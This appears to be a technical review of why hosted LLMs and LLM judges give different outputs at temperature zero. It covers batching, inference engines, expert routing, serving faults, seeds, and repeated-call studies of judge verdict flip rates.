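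The other requests in a batch can affect a model's output even when the batch size stays the same. Qi and colleagues fixed the batch size and varied only the contents and lengths of the other requests. Their software padded every request to the length of the longest, so a longer request in the batch changed the shape of the computation for the one they were testing. Across their configurations, only 52.59% of pairs of runs produced the same text.

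The choice of inference engine, the program that runs the model, can change a model's results even without batching. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same model weights on one H100 GPU in FP16, with greedy decoding and a batch size of one, and changed only the engine. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on a set of school mathematics problems ranged from 61.87% to 78.47%. Some of this difference came from the engines' default settings for processing logits, not from rounding. Ollama produced the lowest score, and the other engines' scores were within about five points of each other.

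Pape and colleagues ran every combination with 12 seeds. A seed has no effect on greedy decoding, so these runs were in effect repeats. On three of the four test sets, the scores from the engine SGLang were the same in all 12 runs. Scores from vLLM, another widely used engine, varied between runs. For one model with 30 billion parameters, they had a standard deviation of 1.44 points on a set of science questions. The batch size was one, so changing batches cannot explain this variation. Pape and colleagues trace differences between engines partly to the reuse of stored prompt results and to custom kernels, which could plausibly affect repeats as well.

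### Tests that end in a decision

Auditors care more about changes in verdict than changes in wording, but few controlled experiments measure anything like a verdict. Qi and colleagues came close by testing 188 requests in which a model had to call an outside tool. Changing the shape of the batch altered the tool call in two of them, or about 1%.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, studied whether batch conditions affect a model's refusal of harmful requests. The first experiment gave small models the same prompts under different batch conditions and used a program to label each answer. The labels changed in 0.51% of the safety tests. Kadadekar then read 63 of the cases with changed labels and found that the model's behavior had really changed in only 17. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different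 words, and the program had mislabeled one of the refusals. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, though it depends on a single reader's judgment.

In a larger comparison of 15 models, rates ranged from 0.00% to 2.39%, again based on automatic labels. Models whose wording changed more often with the batch also tended to change their labels more often, with a correlation of 0.909. Someone choosing a judge could therefore start by measuring how often its wording changes, which requires no scoring, only a check of whether two texts are identical. Kadadekar found no overall effect from the kind of requests that shared the batch, but the experiment could not reliably detect effects smaller than 4.7 percentage points, and in only 22.1% of cases did it confirm that the requests had run together.

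The clearest evidence of a cause comes from Kadadekar's rerun of 55 cases whose labels had changed before. On a standard vLLM server, 22 of them changed again, while none changed on the same machine with batch-invariant kernels. The comparison shows that batch-dependent arithmetic can change a judge's decision as well as its wording. Because Kadadekar picked cases already known to be unstable, the proportion of 22 in 55 can't be used to estimate how often labels change in general.

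Neither experiment establishes the flip rate of a commercial judge. A refusal is a model's own answer, not its verdict on another model's output. A judge that grades difficult transcripts may face close decisions more often than a model that receives plainly harmful requests, so its flip rate could be higher. It could also be lower, since the models in Kadadekar's first experiment had only 1 to 3 billion parameters and commercial judges are generally much larger.

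*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) tests two judges on known hardware, Qwen3.6-27B on one H100 and Gemma-4-31B on one H200, both in bfloat16. Each model grades 40 items with 48 versions of the prompt and both orders of the candidate answers. Each combination gets four calls at each of three temperatures, including zero, for a total of 46,080 calls per model. The design separates variation between calls from variation between prompts. To attribute flips at temperature zero to batching, a study would also have to vary the batch deliberately, as Kadadekar did.

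*Cherry-pick Override* compares verdicts from the same open judge, gpt-oss-120b, on two hosted services, with identical prompts and greedy decoding. The verdicts differed in 62 of 279 cases (22%). This is far more than the changes in Kadadekar's refusal tests, but the comparison did not control for engine, number format or hardware, which may have differed between the services. Some of the 62 verdicts might also have changed on a second call to the same service.

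## System descriptions: expert routing and hosted serving

*Cherry-pick Override* compared one judge, gpt-oss-120b, on two hosted services. Like many other large language models, gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Rounding errors can also change a reply by changing which experts the router picks, and in some designs other customers' requests can change the reply even without rounding errors. A hosted service also puts several steps between the auditor's request and the model, and some of them alter the arithmetic. Outsiders know about these steps mostly from engineers' descriptions and experiments on open models.

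### How a router picks experts

In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through the same weights. A mixture-of-experts layer holds many experts side by side. For each token, the router computes a score for every expert, picks the k experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1. The output of the layer is

y = Σ gₑ Eₑ(h), summed over the k chosen experts,

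where h is the list of numbers that represents the token, Eₑ(h) is the output of expert e, and gₑ is its weight. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the model that Thinking Machines Lab asked about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion for any one token. The router chooses again in every such layer and for every token, including the tokens of the rule and the transcript, so even a one-word verdict depends on thousands of these choices.

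### When other requests fill an expert

Some implementations limit how many tokens each expert may process per batch, which keeps the work evenly spread over the chips. A common limit is

C = c × k × N / E,

where N is the number of tokens in the batch, E is the number of experts, and c is a factor of 1 or a little more that leaves some slack. With 8 tokens, 4 experts, one expert per token and c = 1, each expert has two places.

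Suppose the judge in the refund case is about to write "amounts" or "stops", and expert 2 has the highest score for the current token. Without expert 2, "stops" leads by 0.1. Expert 2 would shift the difference by 0.3 in favor of "amounts". On the first call, one other token in the batch has taken one of expert 2's two places, so the judge's token gets the second. "Amounts" then leads by 0.2, and the judge writes it. On the second call, two tokens from other customers' requests come earlier in the batch and fill expert 2. If the software then skips the layer for the judge's token, "stops" still leads by 0.1, and the judge writes "stops".

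This would happen even with exact arithmetic, so batch-invariant kernels alone cannot prevent it. The operator would have to remove the limit or count places separately for each request. Customers of a closed model usually can't find out whether it has such a limit.

### When two experts are nearly tied

Without a limit on tokens per expert, other requests cannot take a token's place, but rounding can still change which experts the router picks. Suppose the router picks two experts per token, and the scores are 2.10 for expert A, 1.52 for B and 1.51 for C. The router picks A and B, with weights of 0.64 and 0.36. On another call, a different batch size changes the order of some additions, which swaps the scores of B and C. The shift of 0.01 is about one bfloat16 step for numbers of this size. The router now picks A and C, with the same weights.

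Suppose A adds 0.1 to the lead of "amounts", B adds 0.5, and C subtracts 0.3, each before weighting. If nothing else affects the lead, it is 0.64 × 0.1 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.24 on the first call and 0.64 × 0.1 − 0.36 × 0.3 = −0.04 on the second. A shift of 0.01 in two router scores therefore lowers the lead by 0.28 and changes the word the model picks.

A small change in a dense layer's input normally causes a small change in its output, but a small change in a router's input can replace one expert's whole contribution with another's. The resulting perturbation may be much larger than rounding alone would produce, though the margin condition still determines whether the final token flips. Many swaps are probably harmless, because the expert at the cut-off has the smallest weight of those chosen and two experts with nearly equal scores may have similar effects on the token.

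### The GPT-4 conjecture of 2023

On 4 August 2023, a blogger proposed that expert routing explained why GPT-4 varied at temperature zero. According to the summary in Best of AI's *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023), the blogger rejected floating-point error as the cause and blamed the way a mixture-of-experts model processes requests in batches. The blogger's evidence was that GPT-4, and perhaps some versions of GPT-3.5, varied far more than OpenAI's other models. An answer in the OpenAI user forum thread *A question on determinism* gives the simpler explanation that tiny floating-point differences occasionally reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens.

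The blogger's comparison was suggestive, but OpenAI had not published GPT-4's design, and the models could also have differed in size, traffic and hardware. Later experiments favor the floating-point explanation and indicate that the arithmetic changes because batch size does. Dense models such as Llama-3.1-8B also change their output with the batch, so variation doesn't require experts. The Qwen model in the lab's test, a mixture-of-experts model, gave 1,000 identical replies once the lab installed batch-invariant kernels, so routing caused no variation of its own in that setup.

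The conjecture could still be right about GPT-4 if OpenAI's service limited the capacity of each expert, but nobody outside the company can check whether it did. Ayyagari lists routing that depends on other customers' requests as one possible cause of verdict flips in hosted judges, but explicitly presents it as a hypothesis.

### A request's path through a hosted service

#### Before the request reaches a machine

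Some auditors call a model through a marketplace such as OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of several companies. *Forty Questions* (2026), a study that identifies models from one-word answers, made ten calls to Llama 4 Maverick on one day without specifying a company. Four came back with the token counts of an endpoint that served a different model, Gemma 4. The mix-up was apparently unusual, since only about 0.5% of the Maverick answers the study had collected in July and September came from Gemma 4. An auditor who doesn't specify the company may sometimes get a verdict from a different model.

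The service may also add text before the customer's message. In the same study, five models received the current date in text that was not counted in the billed tokens. An auditor can therefore send identical requests on different days while the model receives different prompts.

A load balancer next sends the request to one of many machines. If the machines are identical, the choice doesn't change the numbers directly, but each machine has its own traffic and stored results. Large services may not have identical machines. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Outputs can be equally good without being bitwise identical, and Yuan and colleagues found different outputs even between two NVIDIA GPUs. Joshi and colleagues add that new driver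 or library versions can change low-level results, so the same machine may compute differently after an update.

#### Reading the prompt

A server that reuses stored results for the beginning of a prompt processes fewer tokens in one pass, which can change how its kernels group the sums. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time, so that batching cannot vary. The study finds that quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, makes the resulting divergence worse. If this were the only source of variation and the stored results stayed in place, the first of an auditor's ten calls might differ, but the other nine would match.

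Servers may also split a long prompt into pieces so that it doesn't delay other customers' replies, and the size of the pieces can depend on how busy the server is. The evidence that this changes the numerical results is less direct. Like prefix reuse, splitting changes the number of tokens per pass, and Thinking Machines Lab's example of 80 stored and 48 new tokens shows how the grouping changes.

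#### Writing the reply

Hosted servers can add and remove requests between tokens, a method *CoRun* (2026) credits the serving system Orca with introducing. The batch size can therefore change many times while a judge writes a 300-token explanation. Of the components of hosted serving, the changing batch has the best experimental support, because Kadadekar's rerun of unstable cases linked it to changes in decisions as well as wording.

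Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by using a faster method, often a small model, to guess the next several tokens. The main model then checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those that match its own choices. In exact arithmetic, greedy decoding would produce the same text with or without the guesses. But checking several tokens at once changes the shape of the computation, and in Khan and Kumar R's test of a very small model, this made most texts diverge.

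Large models also need several chips. Each chip computes part of a sum, and a communication program called a collective combines the parts. Both the number of chips and the order in which the parts are combined can affect the rounding. *CoRun* notes that existing deterministic systems use deterministic collectives along with batch-invariant kernels, which suggests that changing the kernels alone is not always enough. Yuan and colleagues' comparison of two and four GPUs gives some experimental support, though a provider that runs every copy of a model on the same number of chips would avoid that difference.

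### What providers state about seeds and fingerprints

OpenAI describes its seed as a "best effort" to make sampling repeatable. Server updates that change the system fingerprint may happen a few times a year. Batches change far more often, so two requests with matching fingerprints may still have gone through different arithmetic.

A seed cannot correct for small changes in the probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1 "amounts" has a probability of 52.5%, and the seed produces 0.523. The software picks "amounts" because 0.523 is below 0.525. If rounding lowers the probability to 52.2% on the next call, the software picks "stops" with the same seed. A small change δ in the logit gap between two tokens changes the leading token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. This effect is largest when p is 50% and almost zero when p is near 0% or 100%. Consistent with this, *Forty Questions*, citing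 earlier work, reports that nondeterminism changes probabilities most between 0.1 and 0.9.

Microsoft's documentation prints three short stories about the origin of the universe, all generated with seed 42. Two of them contain the sentence "Then, suddenly, a tiny point of light appeared" and then diverge within two words. Microsoft reasonably presents the stories as evidence that a seed makes results more consistent, but an auditor needs the verdicts to match.

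Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, makes a stronger promise in its documentation that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, although later model updates may invalidate the seed. The documentation doesn't explain how the service keeps the underlying probabilities the same when traffic changes, so an auditor would be wise to test the promise before relying on it.

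OpenAI may also be phasing out seeds, though the evidence is a customer's forum post, not a company announcement. The post, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the seed is marked as deprecated in OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, and is missing from the newer Responses interface. Anthropic offers no seed at all, according to *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of how models use outside tools. That study calls its Claude runs "deterministic through temperature=0 only", but Anthropic warns that outputs can vary even at temperature zero.

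### Models that no longer accept a temperature

For many recent models, an auditor cannot ask for greedy decoding. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, found that the same request could fail or appear to succeed depending on the route. The table combines its findings with documentation from Anthropic and OpenRouter.

| Model | Service called | Result of asking for temperature 0 |
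|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 reasoning models | OpenAI | error |
| OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 reasoning models | OpenRouter | call succeeds, setting has no effect |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | error |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 | OpenRouter | call succeeds, setting has no effect |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | DeepSeek | call succeeds, setting has no effect |

GPT-5 models differ in whether they let users set the temperature. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one user found by trial that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted a temperature, while another got an error from gpt-5-nano, which allowed only the default of 1.

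When a service ignores the temperature setting instead of returning an error, the auditor gets no warning, and the audit's records show temperature zero for calls that used ordinary random sampling. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, omits the temperature for models that refuse it but still reports their results under temperature zero, with an asterisk. A reader who overlooks the asterisk would compare greedy runs with sampled ones. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, points out that setting the temperature to zero, the usual first remedy for unstable judges, is unavailable on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

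Newer models restrict other settings that matter for judging. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that customers cannot switch off reasoning in these two models, which determine when and how much to reason. An auditor therefore cannot require a verdict without prior reasoning. Both models also reject requests that force them to call a particular tool. Ayyagari used forced tool calls to get verdicts in a fixed form from Claude judges, so repeating that study with Fable 5.1 would require another method, such as the strict output format that Anthropic recommends.

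### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Software faults can also change a judge's reply. In September 2025, Anthropic published a detailed account of three faults that degraded Claude's responses during August and early September.

From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for a coming version with a much longer input limit. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. If the service had routed two identical calls independently during that hour, they would have reached differently configured servers about 27% of the time (2 × 0.16 × 0.84). The error affected at most 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

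Another fault corrupted the probabilities themselves. After a faulty configuration change on August 25, some TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors.

The third fault is the most closely related to temperature zero. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. As a result, different operations ranked different tokens first. In a hypothetical example, one operation calculates the highest probability as 0.2995 in 32 bits, and another keeps only tokens that reach this value. Bfloat16 stores the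 leading token's probability as 0.2988, so the software discards that token.

Anthropic worked around the problem at the time, then rewrote the code in late August 2025 and removed the workaround. This exposed a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it failed also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It switched to an exact method and moved some additional operations to 32-bit precision.

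From the outside, such a fault can look just like a rounding flip, but it doesn't follow the margin condition. Rounding in software that works as designed normally swaps tokens that were almost tied, while a program that drops the leading token picks the runner-up however large the margin was. If a one-token judge scored "non-compliant" five logits above "compliant", rounding would almost certainly leave the verdict alone, but this bug could reverse it. The damage might be smaller for a judge that reasons at length, since Anthropic says that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes and gives this as one reason its own evaluations missed the problem.

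The account does not report how many judge verdicts changed, and it covers only a few weeks at one company. It still gives better evidence of a cause than most studies of hosted judges can, because Anthropic could inspect its own servers, reverse the changes and reproduce the compiler bug.

### Possible causes without shares

An auditor who sees a verdict flip can sometimes identify the cause from the reply. An unexpected token count may mean the wrong model replied, and stray Thai characters would point to a fault. But a different batch size, a cached prefix, another type of chip and a different expert would all typically produce the same result: two replies that match up to some token and then diverge. Several of these causes may also act together, as when a change in batch size leads the router to pick a different expert.

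Ayyagari ran all four judges on a single cloud platform, so differences between cloud companies cannot explain the forty-fold range among them. The study could not determine whether that range came from the models or from how the platform served them. Measuring each component's share would require repeating the same judge calls on the provider's own machines while varying one component at a time.

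## Repeated calls to hosted judges: comparisons and scores

A customer who cannot see a provider's servers can still send the same request many times and count how often the answer changes. The count measures how unstable a judge is on a given task, but it does not identify the cause.

In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) tested five hosted models on eight general tasks, not on judging. They configured the models to be deterministic and ran each one ten times on every task. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model consistently gave the same outputs. They speculate that the cause is servers packing several jobs together, which would be a form of batching.

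They also found a gap of up to 70% between a model's best possible and worst possible performance, presumably calculated by taking the best or the worst of the ten answers to each question. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 questions correctly in every run, 20 wrongly in every run, and the other 70 correctly about half the time. Its accuracy is near 45% in each run, but its best possible score is 80% and its worst is 10%.

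To measure how often individual answers change, Atıl and colleagues use the share of questions on which all runs give the same final answer. Subtracting this share from 100% gives the waver fraction.

### Four judges on one platform

Ayyagari, who works at Google, ran the most detailed test of judges, using Google's cloud platform. The four judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all at temperature zero. They graded the same stored answers from ten candidate models on three public test sets.

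Arena-Hard has 500 prompts from users of a public website for comparing models. For each prompt, the judge saw an answer from an early version of GPT-4 first and the candidate's answer second. It then wrote an explanation and chose the first answer, the second or a tie. With ten candidates, this made 5,000 comparisons, and each judge made every comparison ten times. AlpacaEval 2 works the same way, but has 805 prompts and uses a later version of GPT-4 for the first answer. On MT-Bench, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 without seeing a competing answer.

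The table gives the pairwise flip rate for the first two test sets. For MT-Bench, it shows how often the lead between two candidates on a question changed from one run to another, counting a move from a lead to a tie as a change. The MT-Bench figures cover only the opening question of each conversation.

| Judge | Arena-Hard flip rate | Arena-Hard waver fraction | Disagreement on wavering items | AlpacaEval 2 flip rate | MT-Bench lead changes |
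|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.4% | 34.0% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 9.0% | 39.8% | incomplete | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 12.5% | 39.6% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 13.7% | 37.8% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

(The waver fractions for the two Sonnet judges come from dividing the flip rate by the disagreement on wavering items.)

On Arena-Hard, a second call to Sonnet 4.5 would give a different verdict from the first on about one comparison in 19, compared with about one in 770 for Haiku. The share of comparisons with mixed verdicts across repeated calls differs about forty-fold between the two judges, but in those comparisons the verdicts split about as evenly for one judge as for the other.

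### How the flips are spread over items

Gemini's flips were concentrated on relatively few comparisons. Only 12.5% of comparisons got mixed verdicts over ten calls. Of those, only 26% had a single dissenting verdict, and half split 7 to 3 or more evenly. If every comparison had had the same small chance of a dissenting verdict, a flip rate of 4.94% would mean that about 23% of comparisons got mixed verdicts, and nearly nine in ten of those would have split 9 to 1.

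This pattern explains the disagreement of about 40% on wavering items. If all splits from 1–9 to 9–1 are equally common, disagreement averages 40.7%, close to what Ayyagari measured for three of the four judges. The 40.7% applies only to ten calls; the same even spread would give 50% with five calls and 36.8% with twenty. Haiku's 34% is imprecise because it comes from only about 19 wavering comparisons.

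The concentration of Gemini's flips fits the theory that flips gather on borderline items but does not confirm it, because Ayyagari classifies items as close calls based on the flips themselves and has no separate measure of how close the two answers were. An unclear prompt could also cause flips, and MT-Bench offers some evidence for that. Its second questions often refer back to the first ("revise your previous answer"), but the judges saw them without the earlier exchange. Gemini's lead changes rose from 5.39% on the first questions to 7.54% on the second, and the rate rose for the other three judges too. A compliance judge that receives only part of a transcript might become less stable in the same way.

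### Why some rankings changed and others did not

Ayyagari also ranked the ten candidates separately for each of the ten runs, by their win rate against the GPT-4 baseline. Under Gemini, the same models made up the top three in every run, and the same was true of the top five. Under Sonnet 4.5, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in 51% to 62% of pairs of runs, and under Sonnet 4.6 the top five differed in 53%. (The range for Sonnet 4.5 depends on how one breaks an exact tie. The first version of the paper wrongly stated that both Sonnet judges changed their top three.)

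The rankings are steadier than the verdicts because opposite flips partly cancel over 500 prompts. If flips on different prompts are independent and go between a win and a loss, a flip rate f over n prompts gives the win rate a standard deviation of about

√(f / 2n).

This comes to 0.70 percentage points for Gemini and 0.72 for Sonnet 4.5. Flips will often make a candidate lose its place if it leads its neighbor by half a point, but almost never if it leads by five points.

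Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 had almost equal flip rates, so the flip rate cannot explain why Gemini's top three held and Sonnet 4.5's did not. The likelier reason is that Sonnet 4.5 gave the candidates around third place nearly equal win rates. Ayyagari also attributes the changes to near-ties, but describes the Sonnet judges as "noisier", which on Arena-Hard is barely true of Sonnet 4.5 and untrue of Sonnet 4.6. Haiku shows the effect of a near-tie most clearly. It almost never flipped, yet its top five changed in 36% to 56% of pairs of runs, because its fifth and sixth candidates were exactly tied in three of the ten runs and one or two flips were enough to swap them.

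Gemini's full ranking also changed between runs. On AlpacaEval 2, it ranked Llama 4 Maverick above Llama 3.3 70B in six runs and below it in four. Their win rates were 39.6% and 39.3%, and neither model was near the cutoff for the top three or top five. With each of the four judges, the same candidate ranked first in every run, and no candidate switched between beating the baseline overall and losing to it.

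Even a perfectly repeatable judge would have left much of the ranking in doubt. Ayyagari randomly resampled the 500 Arena-Hard prompts to simulate different test sets, and checked whether neighboring candidates kept their order. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighboring pairs could not be separated with 95% confidence. The number was still six after averaging each prompt's ten verdicts to remove the judge's variation. When the prompts were held fixed and only the verdicts varied, three pairs could not be separated. An auditor estimating an overall compliance rate faces the same two sources of error, and a small sample of transcripts may add more error than an unstable judge.

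Switching to a different judge affected conclusions more than rerunning the same one did. Ayyagari listed 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. With Gemini as the judge, 12 of them held in all ten runs, but only 8 held in every run of every judge used to test them.

### How far the differences belong to the judges

Haiku was less stable in an earlier pilot by Ayyagari, where it compared answers from two recent models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, on 80 Arena-Hard prompts. Its flip rate was about 2.9%, roughly twenty times its rate in the main study, and its verdicts varied on 7.5% of the prompts. An auditor who chooses a stable judge may therefore solve less of the problem than the forty-fold range suggests.

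Between the pilot and the main study, the opponent became an old version of GPT-4, which probably made many comparisons easier, and the judge had to give its verdict in a fixed form instead of free text. Both changes also applied to Gemini, but its flip rate fell only from 6–8% to 4.94%, so whatever made Haiku so much steadier must have affected it more than Gemini. The cause may have been the way Ayyagari enforced the form, which differed between the Claude and Gemini judges, or the service.

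The service may have cached complete replies, which would let it answer a repeated request with the old reply instead of running the model again. (This is different from reusing stored prompt results.) Ayyagari took no steps to prevent it. Every judge flipped sometimes, so the service cannot have answered all repeats from storage, but it may have answered some. That would hide flips, so the measured rates are lower bounds. If stored replies were more common for Haiku than for the other judges, caching would account for part of the forty-fold range.

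A simple precaution is to add a random string to each request so that no two are the same. Ayyagari recommends turning caching off instead where the provider allows it, because the extra string changes the prompt and could affect the verdict.

The ranking of the judges by consistency also depends on the task. Sonnet 4.6 flipped its verdict less often than Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard but changed which candidate scored higher more often on MT-Bench. Gemini looks much steadier than either on MT-Bench, but its average score there was 9.58 out of 10. A judge that gives nearly everything a 9 or a 10 will tie many pairs in every run, and a repeated tie counts as stable.

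Gemini's rates may also depend on its reasoning budget, which Ayyagari set to 128 tokens, the smallest the service accepted, to save time and money. A larger budget could make its verdicts steadier by letting it finish its reasoning, or less steady by adding tokens at which two runs can diverge. The study did not test other budgets, so the rates apply only to this setting.

The study used only one platform, so it could not isolate any of these causes. Calling the same judge through a second provider would at least show whether its flip rate depends on the service.

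### Temperature zero against temperature one

Yagubyan measured how much less inconsistent judges become when the temperature drops from 1 to 0. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. The average share of verdicts that disagreed with the majority for the same pair fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 pairs, including one on which its verdicts split evenly.

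Yagubyan suggests that the remaining changes come from batching and rounding at the provider, but the order of the two answers may be a simpler explanation. In the main experiment, the order was random on each call. The paper says only that the temperature-zero test repeats the comparison, so the order was probably random there too. If so, a deterministic judge that always picks whichever answer comes first on a certain pair would appear to change its verdict, and each answer would win about half the calls.

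Position bias of this kind could explain the whole result for GPT-4.1-mini. Over ten calls in random order, a pair that the judge decides purely by position has an average minority share of about 38%. If six of the 29 pairs were like this and the rest were steady, the overall average would be 7.8%, very close to the reported 7.9% with seven unsteady pairs. However, real flips on seven borderline pairs could produce the same numbers, so the match does not establish that position bias is the cause.

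The paper is also inconsistent about the order. One table defines answer A as the one shown first, while the limitations section identifies A as the answer written by GPT-4o-mini. Both statements can be true only if GPT-4o-mini's answer always came first. In that case, nobody shuffled the answers, and the remaining changes would be real flips. Until someone checks the experiment's code, it is safest to treat 2.8% and 7.9% as measures of inconsistency that may include position bias.

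Ayyagari avoided this problem by keeping the two answers in a fixed order. The pilot also repeated the whole test with the answers swapped. Haiku's flip rate was almost the same in both orders (2.86% and 2.89%), while Gemini's was 6.2% in one and 7.6% in the other.

Two other features of the experiment limit its use for auditors. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so a more ordinary set of answers would probably produce fewer changed verdicts. Yagubyan also calculates that a majority vote needs 11 calls to match the 50-call majority 95% of the time, but this figure is based on calls at temperature 1 and could be quite different at temperature zero.

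Much of the other research on inconsistent judges leaves sampling on. In *Rating Roulette*, for example, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge three times whether each summary was consistent with its source. Agreement between a model's own runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These figures mostly reflect random token choice, so they are weak evidence about flips at temperature zero.

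The study shows that repeatable verdicts are not necessarily more accurate. With sampling off, the three models were 0.2 to 0.7 points less accurate than in an average sampled run, and 1.4 to 3 points less accurate than the majority verdict from three sampled runs.

### Repeated scores

Some judges give a score instead of choosing between answers. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, tested five hosted models on questions and answers from a company's chatbot. Each judge rated every answer for relevance, accuracy and completeness on a scale from 0 to 1, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. Lau calculated the standard deviation of each set of ten scores and showed the results only in charts.

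Lowering the temperature made some models' scores much steadier than others'. Scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became clearly steadier, but those from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed, and Haiku's completeness scores varied slightly more at temperature 0 than at 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores steadied the most. The paper reports their spread as zero in one passage and as "nearly zero" in several cases in another, and concludes that no model was fully deterministic.

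Completeness scores varied more than relevance or accuracy scores. This seems plausible, since the prompt did not specify how much a full answer should contain and left that to the judge. A rule such as "give enough detail" might cause the same problem in compliance grading.

Part of the variation may come from the program that read the judges' replies. Some replies departed from the required format, and the program then recorded wrong or invalid scores for them. Lau does not report how often this happened.

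Haiku's results are hard to reconcile with its near-perfect stability in Ayyagari's comparisons, but the difference between the tasks could explain the gap. When one answer is clearly better, a judge has an easy choice among three verdicts. When it scores completeness, 0.7 and 0.8 may both be reasonable, so the margin between the two tokens may be small. The parsing errors and possible caching could also have widened the difference between the studies.

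*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited how models hosted on Amazon Bedrock score school essays. The main audit ran at temperature 0.7, but a smaller test repeated some of the scoring at temperature zero, with 11 judges each scoring 125 Portuguese essays three times. Each time, the judge gave the essay five marks between 0 and 200, in steps of 40, for a total of up to 1,000 points.

Comparing the two temperatures shows how much of the variance between repeats came from random sampling. That share ranged from 38% to 100% across judges. For the five more expensive judges it was 44% to 61%, so roughly half of their variance remained at temperature zero. Averaged over all the judges in the main runs, repeated totals had a standard deviation of about 43 points at temperature 0.7. If half of that variance remained, the standard deviation would be about 31 points, which is less than one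 step on one of the five marks.

These judges wrote no reasoning, because Sunkavalli limited replies to 100 tokens and asked only for the marks. Ten of the 11 still gave varying scores at temperature zero. Short replies therefore do not guarantee repeatable scores, at least when the judge must give five marks, each on a six-level scale.

One judge, which Sunkavalli does not name, was fully deterministic at temperature zero. It must be one of the six cheapest (Claude Haiku 4.5, two Amazon Nova models, two Llama models and Qwen3-32B), since sampling explained at most 61% of the variance for the more expensive judges. A hosted judge can therefore give identical scores to identical inputs over several hundred calls. This judge might still vary on other essays, because if 2% of essays produced varying scores over three calls, a sample of 125 would miss all of them about 8% of the time. Its scores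 may have been stable because the model had wide margins, because the service computed every request the same way, or because the service returned stored replies.

Temperature had little effect on how strict the judges were. No judge's average total differed by more than 9 points between temperatures 0.7 and zero. Switching to a newer version of a judge could have a much larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6's totals were on average 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5's. To detect such changes, Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at temperature zero at the start, middle and end of the study. Most judges vary a little even at temperature zero, so a single different score doesn't show that the judge has changed. The check is therefore for a shift in the distribution of scores.

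### Why the results cannot be ranked

A standard deviation and a flip rate measure different things. Suppose one judge scores an answer 0.8 seven times and 0.7 three times, while another gives it 1 seven times and 0 three times. Both have a minority share of 30%, but the standard deviation is 0.046 for the first and 0.46 for the second. If the pass mark were 0.75, both judges would pass the answer seven times and fail it three times. If it were 0.5, the first judge would pass the answer every time, but the second would still fail it three times.

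The studies also differ in how close their items were and in the number of calls, so the results below do not show which judge or service is most stable.

| Study | Repeats under deterministic settings | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atıl and colleagues | 5 models, 8 general tasks, 10 runs | Variation in accuracy between runs | Up to 15% |
| Ayyagari | 4 judges, 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons, 10 calls each, fixed order | Pairwise flip rate | 0.13% to 5.16% |
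| Yagubyan | 2 judges, 29 pairs of similar answers, 10 calls each, order probably random | Minority share | 2.8% and 7.9% |
| Lau | 5 judges, chatbot answers, 10 calls each | Standard deviation of scores from 0 to 1 | Zero or nearly zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash, larger for the other four |
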